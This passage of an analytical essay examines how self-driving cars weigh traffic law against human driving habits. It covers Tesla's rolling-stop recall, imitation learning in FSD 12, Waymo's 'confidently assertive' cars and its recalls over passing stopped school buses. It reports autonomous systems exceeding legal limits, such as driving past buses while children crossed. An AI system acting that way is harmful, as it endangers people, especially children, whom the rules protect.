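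After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. The reason given in the recall report was that entering an all-way stop without stopping completely may increase the risk of collision, and NHTSA gave similar reasoning when it acknowledged the recall. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

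Musk's position has some merit, because the function did not operate when the car detected anyone to give way to. The recall was therefore more about how far to trust the car's detection than about cooperation. A full stop gives the car more time to detect a cyclist it has missed.

Stopping from 5.6 mph, pausing for about a second and regaining that speed takes about three seconds longer than rolling through. At the invented prices used earlier for travellers' time and crashes, saving three seconds justifies an added crash risk of at most about 1 in 3 million per stop. Tesla would have needed about 9 million rolling stops without a crash, or 167 for each recalled car, to be 95 per cent confident that the added risk was lower than that. The recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops, so we can't infer much from the absence of known crashes about whether rolling was safe enough.

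In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta because the system might behave unsafely around intersections. The regulator's examples included failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

### Learning from drivers who rarely stop

Tesla then replaced most of its handwritten driving rules with neural networks trained on video from its customers' cars. In August 2023, Musk live-streamed a drive with a test version of FSD 12. He said that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, whereas version 11 had over 300,000 lines of handwritten code (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*).

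At one intersection during the drive, the car slowed for a stop sign but crossed the painted marker without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5 per cent of people in the data Tesla had analysed stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

Kothari doesn't describe that training, but an obvious method would be to select recordings of drivers who stop. If Elluswamy's figure is right, a million recorded approaches to stop signs contain only 5,000 full stops. For full stops to make up 99 per cent of what the program learns from, each would have to count about 19,700 times as much as each rolling stop. The selected drivers may also have stopped because of a pedestrian or a crossing car, and a program trained on them could learn to stop only when other road users are present.

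Inferring a reward would not avoid this problem. If drivers roll through 99.5 per cent of the time, a maximum-entropy model with β = 1 assigns rolling a reward about 5.3 points higher than stopping. An engineer who wants full stops 99 per cent of the time would have to subtract 9.9 points from the reward for rolling. The preference for stopping would then come from the engineer, much as it does when developers correct an imitation-trained program with written penalties.

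The Washington recordings were hard to learn from because drivers rarely came close to one another. At stop signs there is plenty of evidence, but nearly all of it shows drivers behaving in a way that the regulator rejects. The 0.5 per cent figure is uncertain, since it comes from a remark during a live stream and depends on what Tesla counted as a stop. It also doesn't mean that 99.5 per cent of drivers are uncooperative, because someone who rolls through an empty intersection may still wait for another car.

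In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA told Tesla that it was investigating possible traffic violations by cars using FSD, including how they respond to signals and signs. The request does not establish that the cars broke traffic laws, and attributing any violations to imitation of human drivers would be speculation.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs a driverless taxi service. Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said in an NPR interview that when a Waymo reached a four-way stop at the same time as another driver, it used to let the other driver go first (WUKY, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025). By late 2025, a Waymo that reached the stop first had become more likely to take its turn.

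Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Bindley also describes less welcome behaviour. At a multilane four-way stop, one Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno pulled over another for an illegal U-turn.

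Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but Ludwick points out that the rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but also shouldn't obstruct traffic. When a stopped delivery truck blocks the lane, a person drives around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Neither the article nor the interview explains how Waymo made its cars more assertive. Engineers may have increased the weight on progress, reduced a margin, added recordings of bolder drivers or rewritten a rule, so we can't treat the change as evidence about a training objective. The change does show that the company had to choose a level of deference, and that its earlier choice worked poorly in San Francisco's traffic.

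### Moving out of a school bus's way

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. On 17 October, after media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo announced a recall in early December, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

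NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, a car yielding to a school bus could wrongly determine that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then drive on to get out of the way.

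The recall report gives no weights, but a made-up example shows how better or worse predictions can change a car's behaviour under the same reward. Suppose a car loses 10 points for blocking a bus and 4 for moving off too soon. If the program estimates a 20 per cent chance that the car is blocking the bus, the car loses an average of 2 points by waiting, so it stays. If a new release raises that estimate to 60 per cent, the average loss from waiting rises to 6 points, so the car goes.

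Waymo's feature resembles the courtesy terms that researchers proposed for highway merges, and it has the same weakness. Both work only if the car correctly estimates what the other driver wants, and the driver of a stopped school bus wants other vehicles to stay where they are. The documented cause is a badly applied attempt to help another vehicle make progress. The effort to make the cars more assertive became noticeable at about the same time and might seem to be the cause, but Waymo doesn't mention it in its account.

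The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and said that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as its cars passed the buses. The company also reports 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. By its own figures, Waymo is much better at avoiding contact than these incidents alone would suggest. But the law requires drivers near a school bus to do more than avoid contact. In one of the Austin incidents, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

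### After the software update

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. The cars continued to pass school buses illegally, and Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had asked Waymo to suspend its service during school bus hours, but School Transportation News says the company disagreed.

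One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. These details are preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

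Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. A program trained to copy those drivers would have learned to pass a stopped school bus. The Waymo did better than they did at first, and went because a person gave it a mistaken answer. The incident is therefore better evidence about Waymo's remote assistance than about how its program weighs arriving against yielding.

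In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal, the regulator said that most of the incidents happened after the update. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If there had been ten incidents a month before the update and two a month over the following year, most would still have come after it. But the later incidents do show that correcting the fault Waymo had identified was not enough to prevent them. NHTSA has not yet established what caused them.

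Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That would be an improvement, although schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

Other recalls in 2026 also involved priorities. In July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributed Waymo's entry into freeway construction zones to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, to a failure to recognize the zone, or to both. Where the priorities were at fault, the car entered the zone while avoiding another hazard, which can be explained without a preference for arriving sooner.

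In November, days after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A police officer directing traffic overrides the usual order at an intersection, much as a school bus's stop arm does, so a car that has learned the usual order still has to recognize when that order doesn't apply.

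### Drivers' habits, the law and other people's expectations

Developers who train a car on demonstrations have to decide which demonstrations are good. The car could cooperate the way human drivers do, the way the law requires, or the way other road users expect, and these can differ even at a stop sign.

The best argument for following drivers' habits is that traffic depends on them. Written rules don't determine who goes first when four cars reach an intersection together, and they conflict when a delivery truck blocks the lane, but drivers handle both situations every day. A car that ignores these habits can get stuck without breaking any rule, as Google's did. However, drivers also habitually roll through stop signs and pass stopped school buses. Most of these violations end harmlessly, so a dangerous habit can look like good judgement in recordings.

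The case for following the law strictly is stronger when somebody can't take part in the negotiation. A child getting off a bus shouldn't have to work out whether an approaching driver has seen her. A rule that requires a stop every time also offers some protection when the driver or the car's software has failed to notice someone. And a company that decides which laws its cars may bend does so for thousands of cars at once, while legislators can be held to account for the rules they write. But the law is incomplete, and doesn't specify how a car should respond when other drivers creep forward.

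Expectations matter most when drivers have to coordinate. As in the formal stop-sign game, whether a driver can safely go depends on what the other driver will do, which depends partly on what that other driver expects. Google's engineers had recognized this by 2016 and taught their cars to keep to the right of a wide lane before turning right, so that other drivers could pass on the left. The company wanted its cars to follow "the spirit of the road" as well as the traffic code (Waymo, 2016).

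People differ in what they expect of driverless cars. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that makes a complete stop on a quiet, empty street, but she also doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. Expectations also change with experience. Another resident was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He might have expected this from a human driver, but Waymo's cars had been known for their caution. Recordings of human drivers can't show what people have come to expect of a driverless car, and a software update can suddenly make those expectations wrong.

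At a stopped school bus, the law should override drivers' habits, because the rule is clear and children bear most of the risk if a driver ignores it. When four cars arrive at an all-way stop at once, the law doesn't settle who goes first, so a car has to rely on what the other drivers expect, and recordings of their habits are useful evidence of that. An empty all-way stop is harder, because the law is clear but hardly anyone follows it exactly, if Tesla's figure is right. A full stop there mainly protects a person the driver has failed to notice, and recordings of drivers rolling through don't show how much that protection is worth to that person. Requiring the car to stop seems reasonable, since the delay is only about three seconds.
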